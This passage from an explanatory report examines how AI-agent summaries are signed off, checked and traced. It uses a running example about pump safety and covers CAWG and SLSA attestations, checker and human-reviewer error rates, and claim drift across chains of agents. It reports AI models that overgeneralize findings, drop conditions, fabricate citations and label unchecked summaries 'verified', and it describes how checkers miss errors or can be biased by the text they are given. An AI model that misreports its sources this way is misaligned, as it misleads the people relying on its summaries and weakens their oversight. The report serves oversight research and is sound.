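But the Act doesn't require the reviewer to compare a summary with its sources, and it doesn't specify how thorough the review has to be. Because of the exemption, a reader who sees no label on an article can't tell whether a person wrote it, an AI wrote it and an editor reviewed it, or the publisher broke the rule. A sign-off like Brandt's would show which of these happened, but the Act doesn't require one.

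The pump summary would fall outside this part of the Act anyway if it only passed between companies' agents, because nobody would publish it to inform the public.

### Attaching a sign-off with CAWG's identity assertion

A receiving agent can use a sign-off only if it can tell who signed and which text the sign-off covers. C2PA manifests offer one way to provide this information. CAWG's identity assertion is a manifest entry in which a named party signs a chosen list of the other entries. Brandt could use this assertion for the pump summary.

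1. The rewriting agent finishes the summary, and its software computes the hard binding.
2. The software adds Brandt's statement as a custom entry, along with the ingredient entries for A and B.
3. It shows Brandt the list of entries she is to sign, each with its digest. CAWG requires this list to include the hard binding, so that nobody can move her signature to another summary.
4. Brandt signs the list.
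5. The software puts her signed list into the manifest, and the agent's operator signs the whole record.

The receiving agent's software then checks that every entry on Brandt's list also appears in the operator's signed record, that the list includes the hard binding, and that her signature is valid.

Several parties can sign different lists in the same manifest. In one of CAWG's examples, a manifest has six ordinary entries besides the hard binding. One party signs two of them, another signs three more, and only the signature on the whole record covers the sixth. A party can also sign someone else's identity assertion. Northway could use this to confirm that Brandt works for it.

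This precision can mislead a reader who doesn't look closely. After Brandt signed, the operator could add an entry reading "Approved for use at 5 bar". Her signature would still verify, because her list doesn't include the new entry, but a reader who saw both in one manifest might think she had agreed to it. CAWG's 2024 version had an optional field that let her specify the digest of the complete record she expected, but the Content Authenticity Initiative lists this field as unsupported by its software library. In August 2026, the Decentralized Identity Foundation's *DIF Newsletter #64* reported that version 1.3 had removed a related field for naming the other expected signers, along with similar fields. Nobody was known to have implemented any of them. Software that displays a manifest should therefore show exactly which entries each person signed.

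The format also doesn't indicate that Brandt was a reviewer. CAWG's 2024 version recommends roles for the people it names, including author, editor, producer, publisher, sponsor and translator, but none for someone who checked a text against its sources. Brandt can add her own role, but other software might not recognize it. She therefore has to describe the details of the check in her written statement.

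A name can also be removed later. In another of CAWG's examples, a human rights organization protects a woman who filmed violence at a protest by removing her identity from the record. The new signed record has to declare the removal. A company could do the same for a reviewer who fears reprisals, provided the company signs the statement itself so that readers can still hold someone accountable for it.

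### Passing on a verdict with SLSA

SLSA, the framework for software build records, defines a standard format for a signed verdict. In this format, called a *Verification Summary Attestation*, a verifier states that it has checked a piece of software against a policy. According to the specification, people who trust the verifier can then rely on its decision without seeing the records it used. The producer can keep those records confidential, for example to avoid naming a supplier.

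An operator could adapt the format to summaries when the plant's owner won't release the inspection report. Most of the main fields have an obvious use.

| Field | What it records in SLSA | What it could record for the pumps |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Digest of the software checked | Digest of the summary |
| Verifier | Who made the check | Northway Inspection |
| Policy | Rules for passing | Northway's rules, such as "never drop the pressure from a test result" |
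| Input attestations | Signed records the verifier used | The signed records for A and B |
| Time | When the check took place | 2 October 2026 |
| Result | PASSED or FAILED | FAILED |

By default, a pass means only that the software met one of SLSA's levels, which concern how it was built. SLSA lets verifiers define their own values for the level reached, so Northway could define one for "checked against its sources". It would have to publish the policy, or readers would not know what the value meant.

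Exceptions are a problem for this format. Suppose Northway passed the summary but added a warning about the missing pressure. SLSA permits extra fields but requires software to ignore any it doesn't recognize, so a receiving agent with ordinary SLSA software would see "PASSED" and skip the warning. Northway would do better to fail any summary with a serious exception and put the explanation in an extra field. Then an agent that ignores the explanation at least won't rely on the summary.

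Under SLSA, users should also accept only specific pairs of signer and verifier. For example, GitHub may sign verdicts for its own build service, but not for Google's. Without such a rule, the rewriting agent's operator could sign a favorable verdict with its own key and name Northway as the verifier. The plant's operator has to decide in advance which keys to accept for Northway's verdicts, and whether those verdicts are worth having.

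### Whether an AI agent can be the reviewer

Both formats allow a reviewer that isn't human. Oracle's *Verification Summary Attestations* documents a checking tool called Macaron and lists Macaron as the verifier in the tool's verdicts. CAWG's named party can also be software, and someone else may hold the credential used to sign for it. So an agent could sign the pump sign-off in place of Brandt. Whether its signature would mean as much depends on whether it is competent to check and, separately, on whether it can answer for an error.

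An agent can be competent to check summaries. It can read a long report without losing attention, and a tester can measure its error rates by running it on thousands of summaries with known errors, which no human reviewer would tolerate. Those rates are useful only if the test used the same version of the model and documents similar to those in the actual work, and covered omissions as well as false additions. An agent's sign-off should therefore state its version and measured error rates, where a translator's would state the translator's competence.

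Readers may also want a third party to confirm the signer's competence. The Decentralized Identity Foundation reports that CAWG is working to link identity assertions to trust registries, which record what an authority has approved someone to do. A registry query would name the party, the action, the resource and the authority. An engineers' association could then confirm that it had approved Brandt, or a particular agent, to review reports on pumps.

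An agent can answer for its sign-off in some of the ways a witness can. If someone asks why it approved the sentence about safety, it can reread the documents, admit the error and withdraw its sign-off. But its explanation may not describe how it reached the original verdict, and the agent may now run on a different model. It also has no money of its own to pay for two scrapped pumps. If the plant's operator stops accepting the agent's key, the company that runs the agent bears the loss, and it may be able to start the same model again under another name.

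US evidence rules make a similar distinction. They define a statement as a person's assertion and a declarant as the person who made it. Courts can still admit a machine's output as evidence. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 902(13), a party doesn't have to call a witness to authenticate a record generated by an electronic process or system if a qualified person certifies that the process or system produces an accurate result. That person doesn't have to redo the system's work.

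An operator could treat a reviewing agent in the same way. The agent would report its comparison of the summary with A and B, and an engineer would certify, based on test results, that the agent is accurate enough for reports of this kind. The engineer would answer for that certificate but not for having read A and B, and the sign-off must not suggest that she read them. "Reviewed by Lena Brandt" would be false if Brandt had only approved the agent a month earlier. The difference would also matter under Article 50(4), because an agent's check isn't human review.

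### Who answers when the agent cannot

The obvious candidate is the company that runs the reviewing agent. It chose the model, decided which summaries the agent may sign for, and can withdraw the agent if the agent makes mistakes. The company that developed the model may have sold a faulty product, but it has said nothing about this summary and may never have seen the sources. Which company is liable depends on their contracts and the country's law. The sign-off can reduce that uncertainty for the reader by naming a company that accepts responsibility, as Northway does in the example.

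If the same company runs both the rewriting agent and the reviewing agent, its sign-off is like a translation certified by the applicant. The sign-off may still be accurate, especially if the reviewing agent has done well in independent tests, but the company has a reason not to find errors in its own work. If no company accepts responsibility for the verdict, the receiving agent can still weigh it by how often the reviewing agent is wrong, as it would with any other checker.

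A company that signs for a summary's accuracy covers a loss only up to the amount it can and will pay. If the receiving agent sets the wrong pressure and a failure costs the plant $2 million, Northway's promise of up to $50,000 covers at most 2.5% of the loss. The plant's operator bears the rest unless it can recover the money from someone else. The operator also has to answer to its workers for the pressure its own agent set, whoever signed the summary.

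## Whether people and programs can detect an unfaithful claim

Source annotations, attested checkers and sign-offs all depend on a person or a program noticing when a summary departs from its sources. A receiving agent can reasonably rely on a summary that a reviewer or support checker has passed if such checks rarely miss unfaithful claims, but if they often do, "[A, B]", a valid attestation and Lena Brandt's signature are all weaker evidence than they look. Researchers have measured how often people and programs make mistakes, and the rates depend heavily on the kind of text and the kind of error.

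### How a support checker reaches a verdict

A typical support checker works in five steps, although some designs combine them or leave one out.

1. It splits the summary into claims.
2. It rewrites each claim to make sense on its own, so that "their rated pressure" becomes "5 bar".
3. It searches the sources for the passages most relevant to the claim.
4. An entailment model or a language model estimates the probability that those passages establish the claim.
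5. It compares the probability with a threshold, such as 0.5, and combines the results into a verdict on the whole summary.

Mistakes can enter before the checker judges a claim. CAMS, for example, sometimes filled in wrong details when it made claims self-contained. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025), a study of how to train models to make fewer factual errors, notes that the software can also split a sentence at the wrong punctuation mark, and can miss a claim or introduce a new one when it divides a sentence.

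In the pump summary, the verdict could depend on how the checker rewrites the claim in the second step. "The pumps are safe at their rated pressure" could be about the 14 pumps at the plant or about this model of pump. If the checker rewrites it as "All 14 pumps at the plant are safe at 5 bar", the claim clearly goes beyond what the inspectors tested. If it writes "This model of pump is safe at its rated pressure of 5 bar", the claim looks close to the maker's data sheet and could pass. The search in the third step could also return "Rated for 5 bar" but miss the sentence about the 12 untested pumps, which mentions neither safety nor 5 bar.

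The size of the claims matters too. Suppose the checker splits the pump summary into four small facts.

| Claim | Correct verdict |
|---|---|
| The inspectors reported on 14 pumps | Supported |
| Two of the pumps leak | Supported |
| The pumps have a rated pressure | Supported |
| The pumps are safe at that pressure | Not supported |

Two checkers can classify every claim in this summary correctly and still give different verdicts. A checker that reports the share of supported claims gives it 75%, which many readers would take as a fairly good score, while a checker that fails any summary with an unsupported claim rejects it.

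*Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar, 2026) describes a checker that flags a whole text if even one claim is confidently contradicted. This rule would work well for "Three of the 14 pumps leaked", but the sentence about safety would not trigger it because neither source contradicts that sentence.

### How often checkers are wrong

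A checker can accept an unsupported claim (a false pass) or flag a supported one (a false alarm). Hobbs and Hinson (2026), in *GauntletScore*, measured both on the test portion of LLM-AggreFact, a public benchmark with 29,320 claims from 11 datasets. People had labelled each claim as supported or unsupported by a source document. GauntletScore asks two or three commercial models from different providers questions about a claim and combines their answers by fixed rules.

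On average across the datasets, GauntletScore accepted 81.9% of supported claims and rejected 77.2% of unsupported ones. Its balanced accuracy, the mean of these two figures, was 79.5%, about the same as that of the best checker on the public leaderboard. Hobbs and Hinson founded the company that sells GauntletScore. They keep its code and the names of its models secret, but they published its verdict on every claim so that others can recompute the score.

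The average hides large differences between datasets. This table shows results for some of them, converted into error rates, and includes one of GauntletScore's models used alone for comparison.

| Texts checked | Unsupported claims | False passes | False alarms | False passes, one model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News articles with summaries of several sentences (AggreFact-CNN) | 57 | 42.1% | 5.0% | 63.2% |
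| News articles with one-sentence summaries (AggreFact-XSum) | 273 | 15.0% | 35.1% | 24.9% |
| Media dialogues with summaries (TofuEval-MediaSum) | 172 | 41.9% | 8.7% | 52.9% |
| Meetings with summaries (TofuEval-MeetingBank) | 150 | 27.3% | 11.9% | 35.3% |
| Answers to experts' questions (ExpertQA) | 731 | 40.5% | 39.5% | 48.7% |
| Wikipedia claims with cited sources (WiCE) | 247 | 7.3% | 28.8% | 16.6% |
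| Average of all 11 datasets | 6,488 in total | 22.8% | 18.1% | 33.4% |

The first four rows are the closest to the pump summary, and their false-pass rates average 31.6%, higher than the overall rate. On the first row, GauntletScore got 15 claims right that the single model got wrong. In eight of these, checking one sentence at a time isolated a wrong detail in an otherwise accurate summary.

The effect of these rates on a receiving agent depends on how common errors are. Suppose 1 in 10 claims is unsupported and the checker has the average error rates in the table. Out of 1,000 claims, it would catch 77 of the 100 unsupported ones and pass 23. It would pass 737 of the 900 supported claims and flag the other 163. If the agent relied only on claims that passed, about 3% of them would be unsupported instead of 10%.

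However, only about a third of the flagged claims would be real errors, and a longer summary is more likely to contain a false alarm. If false alarms were independent, a completely faithful summary with ten claims would have an 86% chance of at least one (1 − 0.819^10 ≈ 0.86). An agent that rejected every summary with a flagged sentence would therefore reject most faithful ones. It would lose less by ignoring only the flagged sentences.

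Hobbs and Hinson also report a more encouraging result for claims that two models from different providers both judged supported with high confidence. There were 5,911 such claims, about a fifth of the total. The models were wrong about 74 of them, or 1.3%, even though 22% of all claims in the benchmark were unsupported. An operator could have its agent act only on such claims, but would then have to send the rest, about four in five, to a person.

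Some newer models do better on particular tasks. *HalluPeer* (2026) presents a benchmark for finding made-up statements in reviews of scientific papers. Its test on real reviews is informative because nobody planted the errors. People had found 20 among 1,161 reviews. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 caught 17 of them and raised false alarms on only 0.3% of the other reviews. A smaller model that the researchers had trained for the task caught all 20, but its false-alarm rate was 22.1%, so a person would have had to read 272 flagged reviews to find the 20 errors.

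With so few errors, the 85% for Claude Opus 4.7 is imprecise. A standard calculation puts the plausible range at roughly 64% to 95%.

Older tests on difficult cases can make checkers look worse than they are. *FaithBench* (2024) reports that detectors scored around 50% on summaries chosen for their difficulty, and warns that these scores don't carry over to ordinary summaries. On the same collection, *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) reports a balanced accuracy of 84.0% for the best of six models, o3-mini-high, with a different prompting method.

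The human labels behind such scores also contain mistakes. Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs*, reexamined summaries from an existing dataset. A language model suggested possible errors, and the researchers decided which were real. They found errors in 128 of the 500 summaries that earlier annotators had labelled as consistent with their sources. If a checker had flagged one of those 128, the old labels would have counted it as a false alarm.

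The researchers then had two people annotate 150 examples separately. They agreed 88% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.73. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 meaning chance-level agreement and 1 meaning perfect agreement. The team also removed 181 summaries because the annotators couldn't determine whether a suggested error was really an error. A small share of claims may therefore have no agreed answer for a checker to match.

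### Which errors get through

Obvious errors are much easier to catch than subtle ones. *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (2026) compared an automatic detector with human judgements on 50 samples of text about finance. The detector missed 1.1% of errors classed as overt, 46.6% of errors that required checking the size of a figure against the source, and 45.7% of unsupported claims that the text only implied. People also found the implied claims hard to judge, with a kappa (a measure of agreement) of 0.45.

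A summary's mistakes are often subtle. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) describes an audit of AI answers about heart treatment that a checker had flagged. Experts confirmed 59 separate errors, of which 42.4% changed a numerical threshold, 23.7% changed the strength or logic of a recommendation, and 10.2% were invented attributions. Changing "leaked above 6 bar" to "leaked above 5 bar" would be an error of the most common kind, and the sentence would still closely resemble its source.

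The same audit shows how much work false alarms can create. Of 606 flags, 284 pointed to real errors, 235 were the checker's own mistakes, and 87 involved differences between sources or between versions of a guideline. The audit can't show how many errors the checker missed, because nobody examined the answers it passed.

#### Claims that are true but unsupported

A language model may miss an unsupported claim because the claim matches what the model learned in training. Peisakhovsky and colleagues asked four models from 2024 to list every factual inconsistency in a summary, and examined 150 of the errors each model missed. For all four, the most common kind was correct information that the source didn't contain. In one example, the source mentioned a Japanese spacecraft landing on an asteroid, and the summary added the asteroid's real name, Ryugu.

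To test whether the models' own knowledge was causing these misses, the researchers replaced the added facts with similar but false ones. GPT-4o, which had missed all the originals, caught 88.1% of the replacements. It seems to have partly checked whether the statements were true, although the task was to check whether the source supported them.

This is a particular danger for the pump summary. Pumps are usually safe at the pressure their maker rates them for, so a model may accept "The pumps are safe at their rated pressure" as common sense. But the receiving agent needs information about these 14 pumps, and common sense can't establish whether one has a worn seal.

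One drawback of checking a summary strictly against its source is that this can penalize accurate statements. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) compares human and AI summaries of scientific papers for general readers. Human writers often added accurate background that the source paper didn't contain. Their summaries scored below those of all five AI models when checkers could use only the source paper as evidence, but no longer came last when checkers could also use outside evidence. Anyone who publishes such a score therefore has to say whether it measures fidelity to the source or truth.

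#### Claims that combine several passages

A summary can combine accurate facts into an unsupported claim. In another of Peisakhovsky and colleagues' examples, the word "groundbreaking" described a space mission in the source but was used in the summary for research on the samples the mission brought back. The sentence about pump safety similarly combines a rating from B with a test from A.

Checkers also flag faithful claims. A common false alarm in the same study was a fact that followed directly from the source but wasn't stated in it. A checker with this fault would flag "Both leaks occurred above the maker's limit", although it follows from the figures 6 bar and 5 bar.

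*Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (Niwa, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models on 1,913 Japanese claims from AI answers about misleading social media posts. The models did worse when they had to find the relevant content in longer or multiple sources. All six were also less accurate on claims that directly answered the question than on supplementary ones. If this difference holds for plant maintenance, a checker would be least reliable on the claim the operator cares about most.

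#### Missing conditions

Ordinary checkers often miss omissions, as Fox and colleagues found with medical notes. A detector trained specifically on deleted information may still miss them. *Empirical Analysis and Detection of Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Bug Report Summaries* (2026) reports that removed information was harder for its trained model to identify than added text.

Asking an ordinary checker to watch for omissions can backfire if the instructions aren't clear about which ones matter. Peisakhovsky and colleagues told their models to check only the facts in the summary, but the models often flagged missing details anyway. This was one of the two most common causes of false alarms.

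Averaging can also hide errors. In *Faithful by Design* (2026), people rated AI summaries of clinical trials for unsupported claims, which were the main problem. The researchers compared those ratings with the mean score from an entailment model and found a correlation of −0.058, effectively zero. They conclude that such scores can help screen summaries but can't replace human review.

### Overgeneralized summaries of scientific papers

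A summary can also make a finding sound broader than it was. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries from ten language models with the original abstracts or articles. They looked for three changes:

- A statement about specific people or a stated number of them becomes a statement about a whole category.
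- A result in the past tense moves to the present tense.
- A description of a result becomes a recommendation.

Two coders compared the texts, and a third person checked 100 of them without knowing who or what had written the summaries. Agreement was high, with kappas between 0.79 and 0.95.

In one case, a study found that two particular doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. It also specified which other treatments they were receiving. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B summarized this by calling dulaglutide "an effective and safe treatment option", but the study's quoted conclusion doesn't mention safety.

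Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained at least one of these broad conclusions. The models' summaries of the same abstracts contained them much more often.

| Model | Summaries with a broad conclusion, simple request | Same, when asked to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 of 100 | 24 of 100 |
| DeepSeek | 46 of 100 | 87 of 100 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 of 100 | 93 of 100 |

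Asking for accuracy made three of these four models worse. The researchers don't know why, and they tried only one wording. Still, the result suggests that an operator may not be able to make an agent faithful just by instructing it to be. Lowering the temperature, which makes a model's word choices less random, did reduce overgeneralization.

Peters and Chin-Yee also compared AI summaries of 100 medical articles with summaries that experts had written for a medical journal's digest service. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high for the AI summaries. The human summaries didn't differ significantly from the original articles. The experts were writing for other specialists, though, so people in general may draw broad conclusions more often than they did.

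The criteria are easy to apply consistently, but they don't measure how misleading a summary is. Changing "Two of the 14 pumps leaked" to "2 of 14 pumps leak" would count as overgeneralization because the tense changes. That change matters a little, since someone may have repaired the pumps. Omitting the 6 bar matters far more, but doesn't by itself fit any of the three categories. The percentages are therefore best read as how often a model broadens the wording, and only some of those cases would lead a reader to a bad decision.

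The newest models in the study date from early 2025. Hobbs and Hinson cite later figures for unsupported content in general, from an October 2026 leaderboard by the company Vectara. On it, the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI added unsupported content in 6.5% to 19.2% of cases, compared with 5.6% for GPT-4.1, released in April 2025. Newer models are evidently not always more faithful, though these figures don't show whether they still broaden scientific findings.

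### What human reviewers miss

Biro and colleagues (2025) tested whether physicians notice errors in AI drafts. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, they gave 20 primary-care physicians 18 patient messages, each with an AI-written draft reply. Four of the drafts contained errors. The physicians could edit the drafts before "sending" them, and the researchers checked whether the edits removed the errors.

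On average, the physicians missed two thirds of the faulty drafts. At least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each faulty draft, and only one corrected all four. In a survey, 90% said the drafts were trustworthy and 75% said they were safe to use.

The study was a small simulation that put no patients at risk. But the participants were trained professionals working in their own field, and more than a fifth of the drafts were faulty. Errors may be much rarer in ordinary work, which gives reviewers less reason to stay alert.

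Careful review takes time. Researchers at Dartmouth studied a patient portal that uses AI to draft physicians' replies. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that errors and unnecessary details in the drafts can leave physicians with more editing to do. A physician who accepts drafts unchanged avoids that work but risks harming a patient.

People also miss errors when finding them is their whole task. Peisakhovsky and colleagues reexamined a dataset whose annotators were supposed to explain why summaries were inconsistent with their sources. After a model suggested further errors and people rejected the bad suggestions, the number of confirmed errors rose 31%, from 1,627 to 2,131. This is also evidence that people and programs can do better together.

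### Missing an error and never opening the source

A reviewer who reads the inspection report but overlooks "above 6 bar" makes a different mistake from one who never opens the report. Biro and colleagues measured whether the physicians' edits removed the errors, so their result doesn't distinguish between the two. A catch rate of one third could mean that every reviewer compared the draft with the evidence and overlooked two errors in three, or that a third of reviewers made the comparison and caught every error while the rest didn't make it at all.

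Court filings provide clearer examples of reviewers who never opened the source. Hobbs and Hinson describe *Wadsworth v. Walmart*, in which a US federal court sanctioned three attorneys in 2025. Their firm's AI tool had produced nine citations, eight of them to cases that didn't exist. Misreading can't explain why the false citations were missed, because anyone who tried to look up the cases would have discovered the problem.

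A public database maintained by Damien Charlotin listed 2,292 court cases involving fabricated or suspect AI content by November 2026. This count doesn't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with AI and checked properly. It also probably undercounts citations to real cases that don't support the lawyer's argument, since finding those errors requires reading the case, not just confirming that it exists.

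The remedy depends on whether reviewers more often skip the sources or read them and overlook conditions. Putting the exact passage next to each claim makes the source easier to consult, and it made checking about 3.4 times faster in Guan's test. Reviewers who already read the sources but miss conditions would gain more from a list of facts to search for. Researchers could find out which mistake is more common by recording whether each reviewer opened the source and for how long.

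### Whether a second model helps

Using a second model to catch errors that the first misses gives an operator little protection if both make the same mistakes, but it still adds cost and makes the operator more confident.

*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that different models often make the same mistakes. In one collection of 71 models, when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third expected by chance. The overlap was greater between models from the same developer and between more accurate models. Other studies in the review found that models judge their own summaries more favorably, and that a model judging another gives higher scores when the two tend to make the same mistakes.

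These results suggest that the rewriting agent's own model is a poor checker, and that a model from another developer should be better. Pavlíček and colleagues tested part of this idea by giving models 300 real-world claims, each with a fixed set of evidence that included irrelevant passages. The models had to decide whether the evidence supported the claim, refuted it, was insufficient, or was conflicting.

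A single model with 9 billion parameters (a measure of size) gave the right verdict on 186 claims. A model from the same family, three times as large, was right on 156, mainly because it left more claims undecided. Running the small model five times, with the passages in a different order each time, and taking the majority verdict raised its score to 196.

They also built a more elaborate procedure. Two models proposed quotations for or against the claim, a program checked that the quotations were genuine, and an auditor model judged what each one established. The auditor didn't see what the proposers thought each quotation proved. When the procedure reached a verdict, it replaced the small model's. This gave 195 correct answers, almost the same as the vote. Using a larger auditor, or one from another family, did not make the procedure's verdicts more accurate or more independent of the single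 model's.

This is evidence against the assumption that a different developer guarantees different errors. But the study used models small enough to run on one machine and deliberately included many claims with insufficient or conflicting evidence, so it doesn't rule out a benefit with stronger models or ordinary summaries.

Hobbs and Hinson found differences between providers. On a sample of 2,992 claims, their first model missed 32.2% of unsupported claims and raised false alarms on 10.5% of supported ones. A third model, from another provider, missed 20.5% and raised false alarms on 20.3%. The two models' balanced accuracies were within a percentage point of each other.

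The gain from using both models depends on how the operator combines their verdicts. These figures assume that the two models make independent mistakes, which is more favourable than the evidence above suggests.

| Rule | False passes | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| First model alone | 32.2% | 10.5% |
| Third model alone | 20.5% | 20.3% |
| Flag the claim if either model objects | 6.6% | 28.7% |
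| Flag the claim only if both object | 46.1% | 2.1% |

If the first model also missed everything the third model missed, flagging whenever either model objects would still let 20.5% through, the same as using the third model alone. An operator therefore needs to measure how often the two models miss the same errors on its own kind of documents before paying for a second checker. To protect workers near a pump, the operator would probably choose this rule and accept the false alarms.

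A majority vote can also be less accurate than a single good checker. In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, a vote of three models reached a balanced accuracy of 80.7%. A vote that added an o3 model scored 80.2%, while o3-mini-high alone scored 84.0%.

#### What the checker gets to see

Extra text in a checker's input can make the checker less independent or less accurate. Pavlíček and colleagues cite evidence that a model judging a text shifts its judgment towards an earlier score in its input, even when told to disregard that score. The statement "Inspectors have confirmed this" or the rewriting agent's own explanation might influence a checker in the same way. Niwa and colleagues found that all four open models they tested became less accurate when shown the original question and the full answer around a claim.

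This is an argument for showing the checker only the claim and the passage. But then someone has to write the claim so that it stands alone, which risks changing its meaning, and someone has to choose the passage. If the rewriting agent chooses the passage, it can leave out "The other 12 were not tested above 4 bar". The checker should search both documents in full itself and ignore the agent's reasons for its conclusion.

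A checker may give a verdict even without useful evidence. When Pavlíček and colleagues withheld the relevant passages and left only unrelated ones, their systems still gave verdicts on 7% to 14% of the claims. Some of those verdicts may have been correct, because the facts could have been in the models' training data. But even correct verdicts would be worthless to an operator who wants to know what A and B establish.

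### What evidence would settle the dispute

To judge whether a checker is good enough to protect the plant, the operator needs separate false-pass rates for dropped conditions, changed figures, overgeneralized findings and unsupported inferences. Balanced accuracy on a mixed benchmark isn't enough, because a checker can catch one kind of error reliably and often miss another. The test errors should come from summaries that agents wrote, because researchers who insert errors themselves have to guess what agents get wrong and may choose errors that are unusually easy or hard to spot.

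People would have to read the sources and the summaries in full, including summaries that no checker had flagged. At least two people should do this independently and publish how often they disagreed. If a model helps them find possible errors, it should not be related to the checker under test, or both may miss the same ones. Guan used separate models for writing checks and for evaluation, but acknowledges that this is not statistical independence. Reviewers could judge the same summaries under normal working conditions, with a record of which sources they opened.

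Such a study would have to be large. To be 95% confident that a checker misses fewer than 1% of errors of a certain kind, testers would need it to catch 299 out of 299, since 0.99^299 is just under 0.05. If that kind of error occurs in one claim in 100, they would have to label about 30,000 claims to find enough examples, which is roughly the size of the LLM-AggreFact test set. At nine seconds per claim, the average with CAMS, this would take one person 75 hours. Checking the full sources for missing conditions would take longer.

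## Whether lineage survives several rewrites

Tests of support checkers usually compare a summary with its sources after a single rewrite. But agents often work in chains, and the agent that orders parts for the plant may receive a text that four others have already reworded. Unless accurate lineage is still attached, that agent has only the fourth agent's wording and can't trace a claim such as "safe" back to the inspection report.

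### Cao and Dou's five-agent chains

Cao and Dou (2026), in *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, tested whether attaching lineage to a claim helps it survive such a chain. They used only claims labelled "not enough info" in FEVER, a public dataset of 185,445 claims checked against Wikipedia. The label means that the available evidence neither supports nor contradicts the claim. "The pumps are safe at their rated pressure" would get the same label if A and B were the only evidence.

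Each claim passed through five agents. Each agent was a new call to a language model, with no memory of earlier calls, and had to write a concise "verified" summary for the next agent. In the plain-text runs, an agent received only the previous agent's text. In the lineage runs, it received a record containing the claim and its support status, source, evidence and transmission history, and had to return the claim and the record in JSON. No agent received new evidence.

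The five models were Qwen3, Gemma 3, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Granite 3.3, all in small sizes (4 to 8 billion parameters) that anyone can download. In some chains, one model did all five steps. Mixed chains always ran Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Granite in that order. Cao and Dou ran every chain three times with different random seeds, because the models choose their words partly at random.

An entailment model compared each agent's output with the original claim in both directions. The pump examples in this table are invented.

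| Class | Rule | Rewrite of "Two pumps leaked above 6 bar" |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalent | Each text follows from the other | "Above 6 bar, two pumps leaked" |
| Expanded | The original follows from the new text, but not the reverse | "Two old pumps leaked above 6 bar" |
| Contracted | The new text follows from the original, but not the reverse | "Two pumps leaked" |
| Contradicted | The new text conflicts with the original | "No pump leaked above 6 bar" |
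| Drifted or lost | Neither text follows from the other | "The pumps need maintenance" |

Checking the second direction shows that "Two pumps leaked" omits the pressure, which an ordinary support check would miss. Cao and Dou set the thresholds for these classes using 145 outputs that a language model had labelled and a person had corrected.

They also measured unsupported detail, the share of facts in an output that neither the original claim nor the available evidence supports. If an agent turned "The film was released in 2002" into "The film was released in 2002 and won three awards", with no evidence for the awards, half the facts would be unsupported.

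| Chain | Equivalent after one agent | Equivalent after five agents | Unsupported detail after five agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, plain text | 74.73% | 62.67% | 31.1% |
| One model, with lineage | 98.07% | 96.95% | 2.1% |
| Mixed, plain text | 93.53% | 31.33% | 59.0% |
| Mixed, with lineage | 100% | 95.73% | 2.9% |

The single-model figures are averages over the five models. In the single-model plain-text chains, about two thirds of the total loss happened at the first agent. In the mixed plain-text chain, the largest drop came at the fourth agent, Mistral, where the share of equivalent claims fell from 79.27% to 41.60%. Mistral may be worse at this task, or it may have received texts that were already harder to preserve. The experiment can't separate these explanations because the order of the models never changed.

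### Why attaching lineage helped

The improvement with lineage is large, but it may come mostly from copying. In the mixed chain with lineage, the first three agents kept every claim equivalent, and the distance in meaning from the original, calculated from embeddings, was 0.000, so they probably repeated the claims almost word for word. Copying preserves a single claim well, but an agent that has to shorten a long report can't copy everything.

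Cao and Dou didn't test which part of the record helped. A JSON form with a field for the claim might have encouraged agents to copy the claim even without fields for its source, status or history. A run with only the claim field would show how much the lineage contributed.

The instruction to write a "verified" summary may also have affected the plain-text results, since nobody verified anything. An agent could have added details to make a claim sound checked, or corrected a claim it believed was false. Cao and Dou acknowledge that a correction would count as "contradicted" even if it was true.

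*LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025), which mainly passed texts through chains of translations, found that less random word choices and more restrictive prompts reduced distortion but didn't eliminate it. Cao and Dou used a temperature of 0.7, which allows a fair amount of randomness, so a lower temperature might have preserved more of the plain-text claims.

Preserving a claim does not make it better supported. In the lineage runs, the agents passed on unsupported claims with the label "not enough info", and nothing in the system blocked those claims.

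### How many whole chains kept their lineage

Cao and Dou checked separately whether each agent returned the lineage intact. An output passed only if it was valid JSON containing a claim, kept the status, source and evidence the agent had received, and had a history that matched the current stage. In the one-model chains, the pass rates at the five stages were 90.51%, 84.32%, 91.92%, 93.57% and 91.45%.

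The paper gives no figure for chains that passed at all five stages. The final 91.45% isn't that figure, because an agent can pass by accurately copying a record that an earlier agent has damaged. But the five rates do limit what the figure could be. The following are calculations, not results from the paper:

- If no chain failed more than once, the failures add up to 9.49 + 15.68 + 8.08 + 6.43 + 8.55 = 48.23%, so about 52% of chains were intact throughout.
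- If every chain that failed anywhere also failed at stage two, about 84% were intact.
- If failures at different stages were independent, the share is 0.9051 × 0.8432 × 0.9192 × 0.9357 × 0.9145, or about 60%.

The rates combine results from five models, each of which ran a fifth of the chains. If a single model caused all the failures, between 80% and 84% of chains were intact, and an operator could solve the problem by dropping that model. If all five models failed at similar rates, replacing one would help little.

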